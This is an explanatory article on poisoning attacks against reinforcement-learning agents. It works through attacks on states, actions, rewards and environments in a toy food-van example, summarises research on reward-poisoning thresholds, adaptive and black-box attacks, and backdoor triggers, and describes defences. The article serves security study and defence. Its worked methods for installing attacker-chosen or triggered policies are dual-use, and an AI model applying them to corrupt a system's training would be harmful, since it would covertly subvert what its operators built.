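# Where a Reinforcement Learning System Can Be Poisoned: States, Actions, Rewards and the Environment

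## What is poisoning in reinforcement learning, and where can it happen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a numerical score for the result, and over many rounds shifts towards actions that score higher. The method has produced champion-level players of Go and StarCraft, and engineers apply it to driving, robotics and recommendation. In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with this training by altering part of what the agent experiences while it learns. As a result, the agent learns a worse way of acting, one that the attacker chose, or a hidden behaviour that only a particular signal triggers.

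Researchers were already studying how to steer an agent through its rewards in 2008, under the name "policy teaching", as Sun, Huo and Huang note in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020). Most of the security literature came later, from 2017 onwards.

### The training loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard account. It divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of its present situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent uses this experience to adjust its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

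The boundary between agent and environment matters for security. Under the textbook's rule, anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the calculation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot. The agent receives states and rewards and sends out actions, and in the basic set-up it has no separate way to check any of these three channels.

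The usual mathematical model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything from the past that still matters. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the environment actually sends the agent an observation, and that the MDP simplifies this by assuming the observation reveals the true state. An attacker who falsifies states breaks that assumption.

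The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. A reward of 1 at every step, forever, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

### A world with two places

In this example, the agent is a food van that can move between two places, L and R. Every episode (one run of the task, after which everything resets) starts at L and lasts long enough that the infinite sum of discounted rewards is a fair approximation. The agent has three actions. "Serve" gives a reward of 1 at L and 2 at R, and the agent stays where it is. "Travel" gives no reward and moves the agent to the other place. "Idle" gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

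What is each action worth? The answer is its Q-value: the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from taking the action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. If the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

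Serving at R forever gives a reward of 2 per step, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, the highest value possible in this environment. An agent at L that travels gets no reward now and is at R one step later, so travelling is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. Serving at L forever is worth only 10, so the best value from L is 18. Serving once at L and then acting optimally is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, while idling once and then acting optimally is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. The same arithmetic gives the remaining entries for R.

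| Place | Action | Reward | Next place | Clean Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | serve | 1 | L | 17.2 |
| L | travel | 0 | R | 18 |
| L | idle | 0 | L | 16.2 |
| R | serve | 2 | R | 20 |
| R | travel | 0 | L | 16.2 |
| R | idle | 0 | R | 18 |

The best policy is to travel from L and then serve at R. At L, traveling is worth 18. Serving is worth 17.2 if the agent serves once and then leaves, but 10 if it keeps serving at L, because a Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows after the first action.

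A learning agent starts without this table, because it does not know P or R. In Q-learning, a classic method, the agent keeps an estimate for every state-action pair. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r and s′ are the reward and next state it has just received. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. All these methods learn from states, actions, rewards and next states, so an attacker who controls any one of these can influence the update.

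### Online learners, offline learners and regret

An online learner gathers its own experience as it learns. The usual measure of its progress is regret, the total reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) defines regret over T steps as T times the best achievable average reward, minus the reward the agent collected. For episodic training, *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sums the shortfall in value over all episodes. In the two-place world, an agent that always serves at L falls short by 18 − 10 = 8 per episode, so its regret after a thousand episodes is 8,000.

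A no-regret learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is reassuring when no one has tampered with the environment, but it also helps an attacker, because it applies to the rewards and transitions the learner experiences, including any the attacker has altered. If the attacker makes a bad policy look clearly best, the learner will settle on it. Rakhsha and colleagues use this property in their attack on online learners, which requires the victim to have sublinear regret but does not require the attacker to know which algorithm it runs.

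An offline learner must find a policy using only a fixed set of recorded steps, each with its state, action, reward and next state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists the usual reasons for learning this way: live experimentation is expensive in robotics and education, and dangerous in driving and healthcare. Older papers call this "batch" or "off-policy" learning, but many off-policy algorithms keep collecting new data, so the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adopted "offline" to avoid confusion. Rakhsha and colleagues use "offline" differently, for an agent that receives a complete MDP and computes the best policy for it without any data.

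An attacker poisons an offline learner by editing a dataset that has already been collected, and an online learner by intervening step by step as the data are generated.

### Poisoning and test-time attacks

Most early work on attacking reinforcement learning tried to fool a policy after training had ended. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call this evasion and reserve "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage. A typical evasion attack slightly alters the images a game-playing agent receives so that it picks the wrong move. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, describe one such attack on Atari-playing agents that altered only a quarter of the frames, at well-chosen moments, and did as much harm as altering all of them.

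Once the disturbance stops, that agent plays as well as before, because its policy never changed. Poisoning changes the policy, so the damage outlasts the attack. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse learning to find the cheese in a maze. Someone adds a second piece of cheese during training and removes it before the test, but the mouse still heads for the spot where the second piece was.

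The attacker's options also differ. Rewards are among the most useful targets during training, but falsifying them afterward achieves nothing because a finished policy no longer learns from them.

### Why methods from supervised learning do not carry over

Poisoning was already familiar in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. An attacker might label spam as legitimate mail so that a filter learns to let it through. The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022) discusses whether the same attack works in reinforcement learning, with states in place of emails and actions in place of labels. It works on an agent that only imitates recorded behaviour, because the agent copies any actions the attacker has changed. Most reinforcement learning agents seek reward instead, so an attacker has to change what appears rewarding.

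Sun and colleagues describe three further obstacles. One is that an online learner's future data do not exist yet. Someone attacking a supervised learner can often study the whole training set and plan the best poison in advance, but someone attacking an online learner can alter only the current batch, and later batches depend on what the agent learns from it.

The samples also depend on one another, since each action affects the next state. The two-place world shows how this can mislead an attacker. Suppose the attacker wants to hurt an agent at L and looks only at immediate rewards. Serving gives a reward of 1 and travelling gives 0, so the attacker pushes the agent to travel, which is the agent's best action. Similarly, in experiments by Sun and colleagues, shifting rewards in random directions sometimes left the agent better off than no attack.

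Looking further ahead would solve that problem, but the attacker would need to know the environment's dynamics and often knows nothing about them. Experimenting with the environment to build a model of it may cost too much. Sun and colleagues give the example of market making, the business of continuously quoting buying and selling prices.

Defenders also have difficulty detecting poisoning in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution, and defenders have mostly looked for shifts in that distribution. Behzadan and Munir observe that a reinforcement learning agent constantly shifts its own distribution by exploring. Rewards may come late (in chess, only at the end of the game), so there is no running accuracy score to watch. Many agents also act partly at random, so an odd action is weak evidence of an attack.

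A single well-placed change can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, because it may alter the agent's later behavior in ways the agent doesn't recover from. But the attacker can be less sure of causing the intended harm.

### One step around the loop

Sun and colleagues use a recommender system to show where poisoning can happen. The state is the user, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is a click.

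The step begins when the system reads the user's profile. In state poisoning, an attacker changes this description but not the user's true state. For example, the attacker might raise a teenager's recorded age, so that the system learns from and responds to a false profile. The system then chooses an item. In action poisoning, an attacker might insert a different item into the list before the user sees it, and the system learns as if its own choice had produced whatever follows. The user then responds, and an attacker can poison the reward by faking a click or blocking a real one.

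Each of these attacks interferes with a message between the agent and its environment, whereas environment poisoning changes the environment itself. In another example from the same authors, a seller alters the prices of products. This changes what customers actually do, so every message the system then receives is accurate. In MDP terms, the attacker has altered the transition probabilities, the reward function or both.

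For an agent standing at L in the two-place world, the four points of attack look like this:

| Point of attack | What the agent experiences | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| State | "You are at R" | It is at L |
| Action | It chose to travel | It idled |
| Reward | Serving paid 0 | Serving paid 1 |
| Environment | Travelling failed and left it at L | Travelling now fails half the time |

The categories in the table can overlap. For example, an attacker can change a reward on its way to the agent or change the rule that generates it, and the agent may receive the same number either way. Many learners also keep an experience memory, a store of past steps that they reuse for training. Behzadan and Munir list this memory as a separate target because an intruder with access to it could rewrite any past record. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a different classification in *Enhancing Security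 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with five targets, including the policy itself.

Researchers have not studied the four targets equally. The short review of earlier work in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites seven papers on reward poisoning, two on changing the transition dynamics and one on action poisoning. One paper's citations are only a rough guide to where the effort has gone.

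### What the attacker wants

Untargeted poisoning aims only to lower the agent's reward. In the two-place world, the worst outcome is an agent that never serves, which earns 0 whether it idles or shuttles back and forth. Sun and colleagues argue that untargeted poisoning is usually harder than targeted poisoning for an attacker who does not know the environment. The attacker must first learn what bad behaviour looks like there, which is as hard as the agent's own learning problem.

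The attacker can instead pick a target policy and lead the agent to it. Success is then measured by how closely the learned policy matches the target, whatever reward it earns. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to serve everywhere. An unpoisoned agent already serves at R, so the attacker only has to make it serve at L, where it should travel. From L, the target policy is worth 10, compared with 18 for the clean policy, a loss of about 44 per cent. Since every episode starts at L, an agent that has fully adopted the target policy never reaches R again.

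The two goals overlap. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* treats an untargeted attack as one with many acceptable targets: all the policies whose value falls below some threshold. If the threshold is 10, "serve everywhere" is one of those targets.

A backdoor is a target policy that the agent follows only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In ordinary states the agent behaves properly. A backdoored agent in the two-place world might travel to R and serve there as a normal agent would, but idle whenever a certain lamp is lit. The trigger can be as simple as a square that never occurs in the original environment, an example given in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The attacker has to plant the behaviour during training and then set it off after deployment. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature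 that need control over both training and test data. To make the agent link the trigger with the behaviour, the attacker combines several points of attack.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers usually sort attackers into white-box, with full knowledge of the system, and black-box, with little or none. Vassilev and colleagues define full knowledge as knowing the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). That definition works for a classifier but is incomplete for reinforcement learning, where an attacker may know the agent but not its environment, or the reverse. Behzadan and Munir therefore treat knowledge of the agent and knowledge of the environment separately.

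The attackers in the literature differ considerably in these respects. All the attackers discussed below can observe the interaction between an online learner and its environment, but they differ in what else they know.

| Attacker | Environment's MDP | Learner's algorithm | Learner's current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | known | known | known |
| Rakhsha and colleagues | known | unknown | unknown |
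| White-box, in Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | known |
| Black-box, in Sun and colleagues | unknown | known | unknown |
| "Tapping" | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" can mislead about how much an attacker knows. The white-box attacker of Sun and colleagues knows less about the environment than the attacker of Rakhsha and colleagues, who cannot see inside the agent. Sun and colleagues' black-box attacker still knows which learning algorithm the victim runs, and uses it to train an imitation of the victim on the same data. Only their tapping attacker, which they define but do not test, has nothing beyond the intercepted traffic.

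How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who knows the two-place world can work out all six Q-values before training begins. One who only eavesdrops must wait for the agent to move to R and serve there. Until then, the attacker cannot tell that R gives a reward of 2, and has no reason to think that keeping the agent at L would reduce the agent's reward.

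## What can an attacker achieve by changing rewards?

Changing rewards is the most direct way to steer an agent, because the agent learns to maximise them. In the two-place world, suppose an attacker wants the van to stay at L and serve there. Under the true rewards, serving at L forever is worth 10 and travelling to R is worth 18, so the attacker has to close a gap of 8.

The attacker can make staying at L the better choice by raising the reward for serving there. The van collects that reward at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 each extra unit adds 10 to the value of staying, and an increase of just over 0.8 is enough. The attacker could instead cut the reward for serving at R. The van spends the first step travelling, so the cut applies only from the second step. Each unit therefore takes 9 off the value of leaving, and the attacker needs a cut of just over 0.89. A penalty on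 travelling from L applies only once, so it must be just over 8 to cover the whole gap. An attacker who makes all three changes by the same amount shifts the difference between staying and leaving by 10 + 9 + 1 = 20 per unit, and needs just over 0.4 on each.

| Change | Size (just over) | False reward | Attacker's cost once the van stays at L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise "serve" at L | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 per step |
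| Cut "serve" at R | 0.89 | 1.11 | none |
| Cut "travel" at L | 8 | −8 | none |
| All three together | 0.4 each | 1.4, 1.6 and −0.4 | 0.4 per step |

Which attack changes the rewards least depends on how the change is measured. Spreading the attack over three rewards keeps each change small. An attacker who inflates the reward for serving at L must keep inflating it for as long as the van stays there, whereas one who cuts the reward at R has nothing more to change once the van stops going to R. Penalising travel also requires no changes in the long run, but a reward of −8 would stand out in a world where rewards run from 0 to 2.

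### Editing recorded rewards

The simplest case is an offline learner, because the attacker can see all the data before choosing what to change. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner that first builds a model of the environment, then computes the best policy for that model. It builds the model by averaging the recorded rewards for each state-action pair and counting how often each pair led to each next state. The attacker has the dataset and knows how the learner builds its model, but can change only the rewards.

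The attacker looks for the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy best in the learner's model. For every state s and every action a other than the target action, the Q-values must satisfy

Q(s, target action) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε

where ε is a small margin that rules out ties. All the constraints are linear, so this is a convex problem, and standard software finds the exact optimum. A solution always exists, because one can run the Bellman equation backwards. For any table of Q-values, the rewards R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)] produce exactly that table. An attacker with no limit on the changes can therefore install any policy in this learner.

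"Smallest" can mean the sum of all the changes, the square root of the sum of their squares, or the largest single change, and the best attack depends on which measure is used. Suppose the dataset holds 100 records of each of the six state-action pairs in the two-place world. If the attacker minimizes the sum, the best attack is to raise the reward for serving at L, which takes a total change of 100 × 0.8 = 80, against 120 for the three-way change. If the attacker minimizes the largest single change, the three-way change is best. If the attacker minimizes the square root of the sum of squares, the best attack is a blend that raises the reward for serving at L by about 0.44, lowers the reward for serving at R by 0.40 and lowers the reward for travelling by 0.04.

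The number of records matters too. Because the learner averages the rewards across records, an attacker can poison a step that the data rarely cover with a smaller total change. If the dataset held only 10 records of serving at R, lowering their average reward by 0.89 would take a total change of 8.9, far less than 80.

Ma and colleagues also bound how much an attacker must change the rewards, without solving the optimization problem. Let g be the largest gap, over all states, between the clean Q-value of the best rival action and that of the target action. If an attack is measured by its largest single change to a reward, the minimum lies between (1 − γ)g/2 and (1 + γ)g/2, ignoring the margin ε. In the two-place world, g is 18 − 17.2 = 0.8, so the bounds are 0.04 and 0.76, and the true minimum is 0.4. An attacker can use these bounds to estimate the required change from clean data before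 committing to an attack.

The smallest test had two states. The agent received a reward of 1 for staying put and 0 for moving to the other state, and the attacker wanted it always to move. The optimal attack swapped the two rewards. This changed the value of staying from 10 to 9 and the value of moving from 9 to 10.

Some learners limit which policies an attacker can install. The same paper attacks a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The regulator's action is always a linear function of the state, so the attacker can only install linear policies that are optimal for some valid cost function.

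### A defence against thrifty attackers

An attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible leaves evidence of the attack. After the blended attack on the two-place world, serving and travelling at L are almost exactly tied, because the attacker stopped as soon as serving came out ahead. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, use such near-ties to build a defence. Their agent receives a complete MDP with poisoned rewards and assumes that the attacker made the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes to the rewards, that puts the target policy ahead of all others by a fixed margin.

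The agent knows the target policy because it is the best policy under the poisoned rewards. It then looks for alternatives that differ from the target in one action and fall short of it by exactly the attacker's margin. An attacker that changes the rewards as little as possible may have made these alternatives look worse, but had no reason to do so for any that fall short by more. The true rewards must therefore equal the poisoned rewards plus a non-negative multiple of a known correction for each alternative at that margin. The agent cannot tell how large those multiples are, so it uses a linear program to find the policy that does best in the worst case.

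The defence guarantees that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards, which the agent can calculate. In an example with four states in a chain, the best policy scores 0.34 on the true rewards and the attacker's target policy scores −0.42. The defended agent scores 0.03, recovering more than half of the loss.

Banihashem and colleagues' bounds on the remaining damage require a condition on how the defence policy overlaps with the suspected changes. If that condition fails, they find, the defended agent may in the worst case do worse than an agent that falls for the attack. The method also depends on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. The agent doesn't need to know the exact margin, but it does need an upper limit on it. If an attacker penalised travelling by 20 instead of 8, there would be no near-tie at L to find, though the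 change would be easier to notice.

### How large must each change be?

In 2019, Huang and Zhu studied online reward poisoning of a Q-learning agent that receives falsified costs (rewards with the sign reversed). Each falsified cost depended only on the current state and action, so the agent faced a fixed reward function and its estimates still converged. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Ma and colleagues drop that restriction. Their attacker knows the environment and sees the agent's table of Q-values at every step, but can change each reward by at most Δ. An attack succeeds if the expected number of steps at which the agent's table does not match the target policy is finite.

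If Δ is small enough, no attack works. Changing every reward by Δ forever moves a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), which is 10Δ when γ is 0.9. An attacker can therefore raise the target action's Q-value by at most 10Δ and lower its rival's by at most 10Δ. In this example, without interference, the gap between them at L is 0.8, so if Δ is below 0.04, the attack fails however much the attacker knows, and the agent learns the correct policy.

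The upper threshold, above which an attack always exists, is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap, or 0.76 in the two-place world. The lower and upper thresholds also bound the largest change in the offline problem. Between them, the theory does not determine whether an attack exists, but the three-way change of just over 0.4 shows that one can succeed well below 0.76. The attack that Zhang and colleagues use in their proof changes rewards more than necessary here. At the threshold, it changes the rewards for serving and travelling at L by 0.76 each. It also slightly raises the reward for serving at R, because the target policy serves there too, and this makes R more attractive.

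The thresholds were also loose in their experiments. In a chain of five states, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, yet every type of attack they tested still worked with a limit of 0.1.

The lower threshold grows with the gap between the best action and the next best, which suggests that a designer can make an agent harder to poison by choosing rewards that widen this gap. Doubling every reward would double the threshold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit doesn't grow as well.

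### Attackers who watch the agent learn

Successful attacks can differ enormously in speed. A non-adaptive attacker chooses a false reward for each step in advance and waits for the agent to discover it. The agents in this work explore by occasionally taking a random action, and the number of steps they need to try everything can grow exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker uses the agent's current Q-values to choose false rewards that steer it. In the attack that Zhang and colleagues design, the attacker begins with the target state farthest from the start, rewards the agent for heading there, and changes its behaviour in that state. The attacker then moves on to the next-farthest target state without undoing the earlier changes. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states.

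That result holds only if the attacker has a higher limit on each change and targets only a few states. To reach a new target state, the agent may have to pass through states where the attacker has already fixed its behaviour, and only a random action can make it deviate there. Part of the bound is therefore multiplied by |A|/ε once for every target state, where |A| is the number of actions and ε is now the agent's exploration rate. With three actions and 10 per cent exploration, that factor is 30. The whole bound stays polynomial only if the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of states.

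In the five-state chain, where each move gave the agent a reward of -0.1, a non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 on reward changes left the agent off target for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 left it off target for about 30. The higher limit doesn't explain most of the difference, since raising it improved non-adaptive attacks only a little. At a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks had no advantage. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of off-target steps grew roughly exponentially with chain length under the non-adaptive attack, but only linearly under the adaptive attacks, which is better than the theoretical guarantee.

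An attacker can also be trained by reinforcement learning. When training started from scratch, the attacker did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests. When training started from the hand-designed attack, the attacker cut the number of steps in the chain from 30 to 13, and in one test on a 10 × 10 grid from about 1,000 to about 500.

### Attackers who know neither the agent nor the environment

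Few real attackers could read an agent's Q-values. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang, Zhu and Singla, 2021) studies an attacker who starts out knowing neither the learner's algorithm nor the environment. Xu, Zeng and Singh argue in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that attacks of this kind, which suit small tables of states, can need as much computation as the learner or more. Their attacker sees only the current state, action and reward, and cannot learn from the past.

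An attacker who doesn't know how the agent learns can still assume that, under a fixed reward function, it will mostly take the best policy's actions. This assumption is close to the no-regret guarantee. The attacker therefore invents a false reward function whose best policy is bad under the true rewards. If the false rewards match the true ones for the actions that policy takes, the attacker has to change rewards only when the agent departs from it.

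This also explains why careless attacks fail. Suppose an attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward at random moments. If all episodes have the same length, every policy loses the same amount on average, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Xu and colleagues propose two alternatives, both of which use a randomly chosen policy. "Action evasion" penalises the agent whenever it does what the random policy would do, and "action inducing" penalises it whenever it does anything else. The two-place world has nine possible random policies, each of which assigns one action to each place. If the penalty is above 18, which is large enough to determine the outcome in every case, action evasion leaves the van's best policy intact in four cases, reduces the value of its policy from 18 to 10 in another four, and reduces it to 0 in one. Action inducing is harsher, leaving the value at 18 in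 one case and reducing it to 10 in three and to 0 in five.

In larger environments, the attacks had no such clear ranking. The experiments covered six deep learning algorithms on eight simulated control tasks, with the attacker corrupting between 0.5 and 20 per cent of the training steps. Each attack was judged by the best policy the agent had at any point in training, which is a strict standard for the attacker. Random interference usually achieved little. Action evasion and action inducing did serious damage in most cases, but which one worked better varied from task to task, and both failed against one algorithm on a lunar-landing game. Neither method can make the agent learn a specific policy chosen by the attacker.

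Offline deep learners are harder to mislead, because the attacker cannot influence which data are collected. Modern offline algorithms are also "pessimistic": they avoid behaviour the dataset doesn't cover. If the dataset records an expert's behaviour, the agent still has the expert's actions to learn from, whatever the rewards are. Ma and colleagues' result doesn't apply to such learners, since it assumes a learner that treats its model as accurate everywhere.

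*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) presents an attack that works within this constraint. The attacker has the whole dataset but doesn't know which algorithm the victim will use. It first trains an agent on the data with all rewards reversed, which yields a bad policy that the dataset covers. It also trains several good policies, then raises the rewards of recorded actions close to the bad policy's choices and lowers the rewards of those close to the good policies' choices.

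They tested the new attack on six combinations of dataset and algorithm, with the same budget as reversing 30 per cent of the rewards at random. The agents' scores added up to 488 without an attack, 414 after random reversal and 331 after the new attack, which is about a third lower than without an attack. The new attack did the most damage in four of the six cases. In one of the other two, an attack adapted from the online work cut the score from 44 to below 2, while the new attack cut it only to 38.

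Reversing every reward in the data usually ruined the agent, but one agent trained on recordings of a walking robot still scored 68, compared with 82 without the attack. Most of what that agent learned came from the recorded behaviour, and no reward attack could have removed it.

In *Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* (2025), Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović propose a defence for a newer kind of learner, the in-context learner. This is a network that has trained on many tasks and adapts to a new one by reading the history of its own attempts, without changing its weights. They train the network together with an attacker that learns to poison its rewards, so the network practises inferring good actions from histories that contain false rewards. In tasks with a single state, the network outperformed standard algorithms designed to withstand corrupted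 rewards.

### Environments that resist

The thresholds of Zhang and colleagues limit the size of each change to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers the total change over a long training run. If that total grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the attacker has to keep altering rewards at the same average rate for as long as training lasts. In a sublinear attack, the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average change per episode shrinks toward zero. The paper proves a condition that separates the environments where a sublinear attack can install a given target policy from those where it cannot.

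They work with linear MDPs, where d numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair, and the reward and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features. The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of the features, with weights θₕ. An ordinary tabular MDP is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature.

The attacker knows the environment and can replace any reward the learner receives. The paper calls an environment attackable for a target policy if, against every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes while keeping the sum of all reward changes sublinear.

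To test this, one solves a convex quadratic program. It searches for false weights θ†ₕ that make the margin ε as large as possible under three constraints:

- **Margin:** in every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value under the false rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
- **Free target:** in those states, the target action's reward keeps its true value.
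- **Size:** the length of each list of false weights is at most √d.

The environment is attackable exactly when the largest possible ε is positive.

The margin constraint gives the learner a clear reason to prefer the target policy. The free-target constraint means that the attacker alters none of the rewards the learner receives while following that policy. In the two-place world, this rules out raising the reward for serving at L, whether alone or as part of the three-way change, because the attacker would have to keep altering that reward forever. It allows cuts to the rewards for travelling at L and serving at R. The target policy also serves at R, but a van that starts at L and stays there never visits R. Without the increase at L, an attacker who wants to keep every change small has to cut both rewards by just over 0.8, twice the size of the three-way change, but can eventually stop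 altering the rewards the learner receives.

The size constraint keeps the false rewards within the range the model allows. With six features, one for each state-action pair, the limit is √6, or about 2.45. A reward of −8 for travelling breaks this limit, even after halving all the rewards to fit the paper's scale of 0 to 1.

A positive margin limits how much the attacker must change the rewards. Each time the learner departs from the target policy, it loses at least ε under the false rewards. A no-regret learner's total loss is sublinear, so the number of departures, which is at most the total loss divided by ε, is sublinear too. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs, and by a limited amount each time, so the total change is also sublinear.

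The proof of the opposite direction uses LSVI-UCB, a learner that estimates Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus for actions whose values are uncertain. If a sublinear attack made LSVI-UCB follow the target policy almost always, the learner would observe the target actions' rewards many times, while the attacker's total changes would be comparatively small. Its estimates for those actions would therefore have to approach the true values. Those estimates would also have to be at least as high as the estimates for all other actions, and one could use them all to construct false weights that meet the three constraints with a margin of zero or more. If the program's best margin is negative, no such weights exist, so no such attack is possible. A separate argument covers a best margin of exactly zero.

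The authors call environments without a positive margin intrinsically robust, because the protection comes from the environment rather than from a special defence in the learner. Shared features are one source of this protection. Imagine a one-step task in which the van sells either one crate for a reward of 0.5 or two for a reward of 1, and the attacker wants it to sell one. A learner that assumes reward is proportional to the number of crates has only one weight to estimate. Keeping the reward for one crate at its true value fixes that weight, which fixes the reward for two crates at 1. The best margin the attacker can achieve is −0.5, so the task is robust. If the learner instead estimates the reward for each option separately, the attacker can report a low reward for two crates and leave the reward for one unchanged, so the same task is attackable.

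Here, "robust" means only that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack, because an environment counts as attackable only if the attack works against all of them. The proof uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB as the learner that resists. LSVI-UCB normally uses a constant amount of regularisation, which pulls its estimates towards zero, but in the modified version this amount grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The paper shows that this version is still no-regret, although its bound on regret grows as T^(3/4) over T episodes, faster than the usual √T.

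Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues propose a two-stage attack for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. The attacker first steers the learner towards the target policy while recording the true rewards, then uses those records to calculate penalties for all other actions. The total tampering grows roughly as T^(3/4), but only under many conditions, including a specific type of learner and enough varied data. An environment that the procedure classifies as unattackable might still be vulnerable to a different attack.

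### Testing the prediction

Few interesting tasks are linear in their raw form. The experiments therefore used CTRL, a method in which a neural network learns features that make a task approximately linear. They covered four standard tasks: a frozen-lake grid, a running robot called Half-Cheetah, a car in a valley and a pendulum. The attacker wanted the agent on the lake to miss its goal, the robot to run backwards, the car to climb the wrong hill and the pendulum to stay at a right angle.

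CTRL produces different features each time it runs, and the program's classification varied with them. By stopping some runs early and tuning settings by hand, the authors collected 100 representations that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. They then attacked learners for up to 20,000 episodes and checked whether the attacker changed the rewards less as training went on and whether the learner showed the behaviour the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

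| Task | Attackable: spending | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: spending | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were good, though in 7 to 12 per cent of the "robust" cases the learner still did what the attacker wanted. The cost test is also weaker than the theory, because it fits a straight line to the attacker's early costs and checks whether later costs stay below it. An attacker whose costs accrued at a lower but constant rate would pass, although the total would still grow in proportion to the length of training. The paper acknowledges that both measures have limitations.

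A further experiment added noise to randomly generated linear MDPs to test how easily their classification changes. With noise in the rewards, clear cases kept their classification at least 98 per cent of the time, but for cases with a margin within 0.1 of zero, this fell to 60 per cent at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed a classification, but even a little noise in the features often did.

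That sensitivity matters because a deep learner has to work out the features for itself. A designer who finds that one learned representation of a robot is robust cannot assume that the next training run will produce another robust one. The paper states that its guarantee applies to the linear representation and may not hold for the original environment.

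## What happens when the agent is shown false states?

An attacker who falsifies states can ruin what the agent learns from its rewards without changing any of them. The record of each step contains the current state and the next state, and falsifying one has a different effect from falsifying the other.

If the attacker falsifies the current state, the learner credits the reward to the wrong state. For example, if the van serves at R and receives a reward of 2, but the attacker changes the recorded state to L, the learner raises its estimate for serving at L. If the attacker falsifies the next state, the learner credits the reward to the right state and action but is wrong about where the action led. A Q-learning agent then updates its estimate for that action using the value of the false next state.

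False next states alone can produce the worst outcome in the two-place world. Suppose an offline learner has records of all six state-action pairs, and an attacker edits the next state in two of them. In the edited data, idling at L leads to R, and travelling from L leaves the van at L. Idling at L now appears to be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 17.2 for serving and 16.2 for travelling. The learner therefore idles at L, where it stays and earns nothing.

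The timing of the attack also matters. An online learner uses each state twice, as the next state in one record and the current state in the following one, and chooses its next action based on it. An attacker who alters a state in transit therefore corrupts two records and may also change what the agent does. Editing a stored buffer cannot change the agent's past actions, but the attacker can alter one copy of the state and leave the other. A defender could look for the resulting inconsistency, where R is recorded as the state after idling but the next record starts at L.

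### A false report and a changed world

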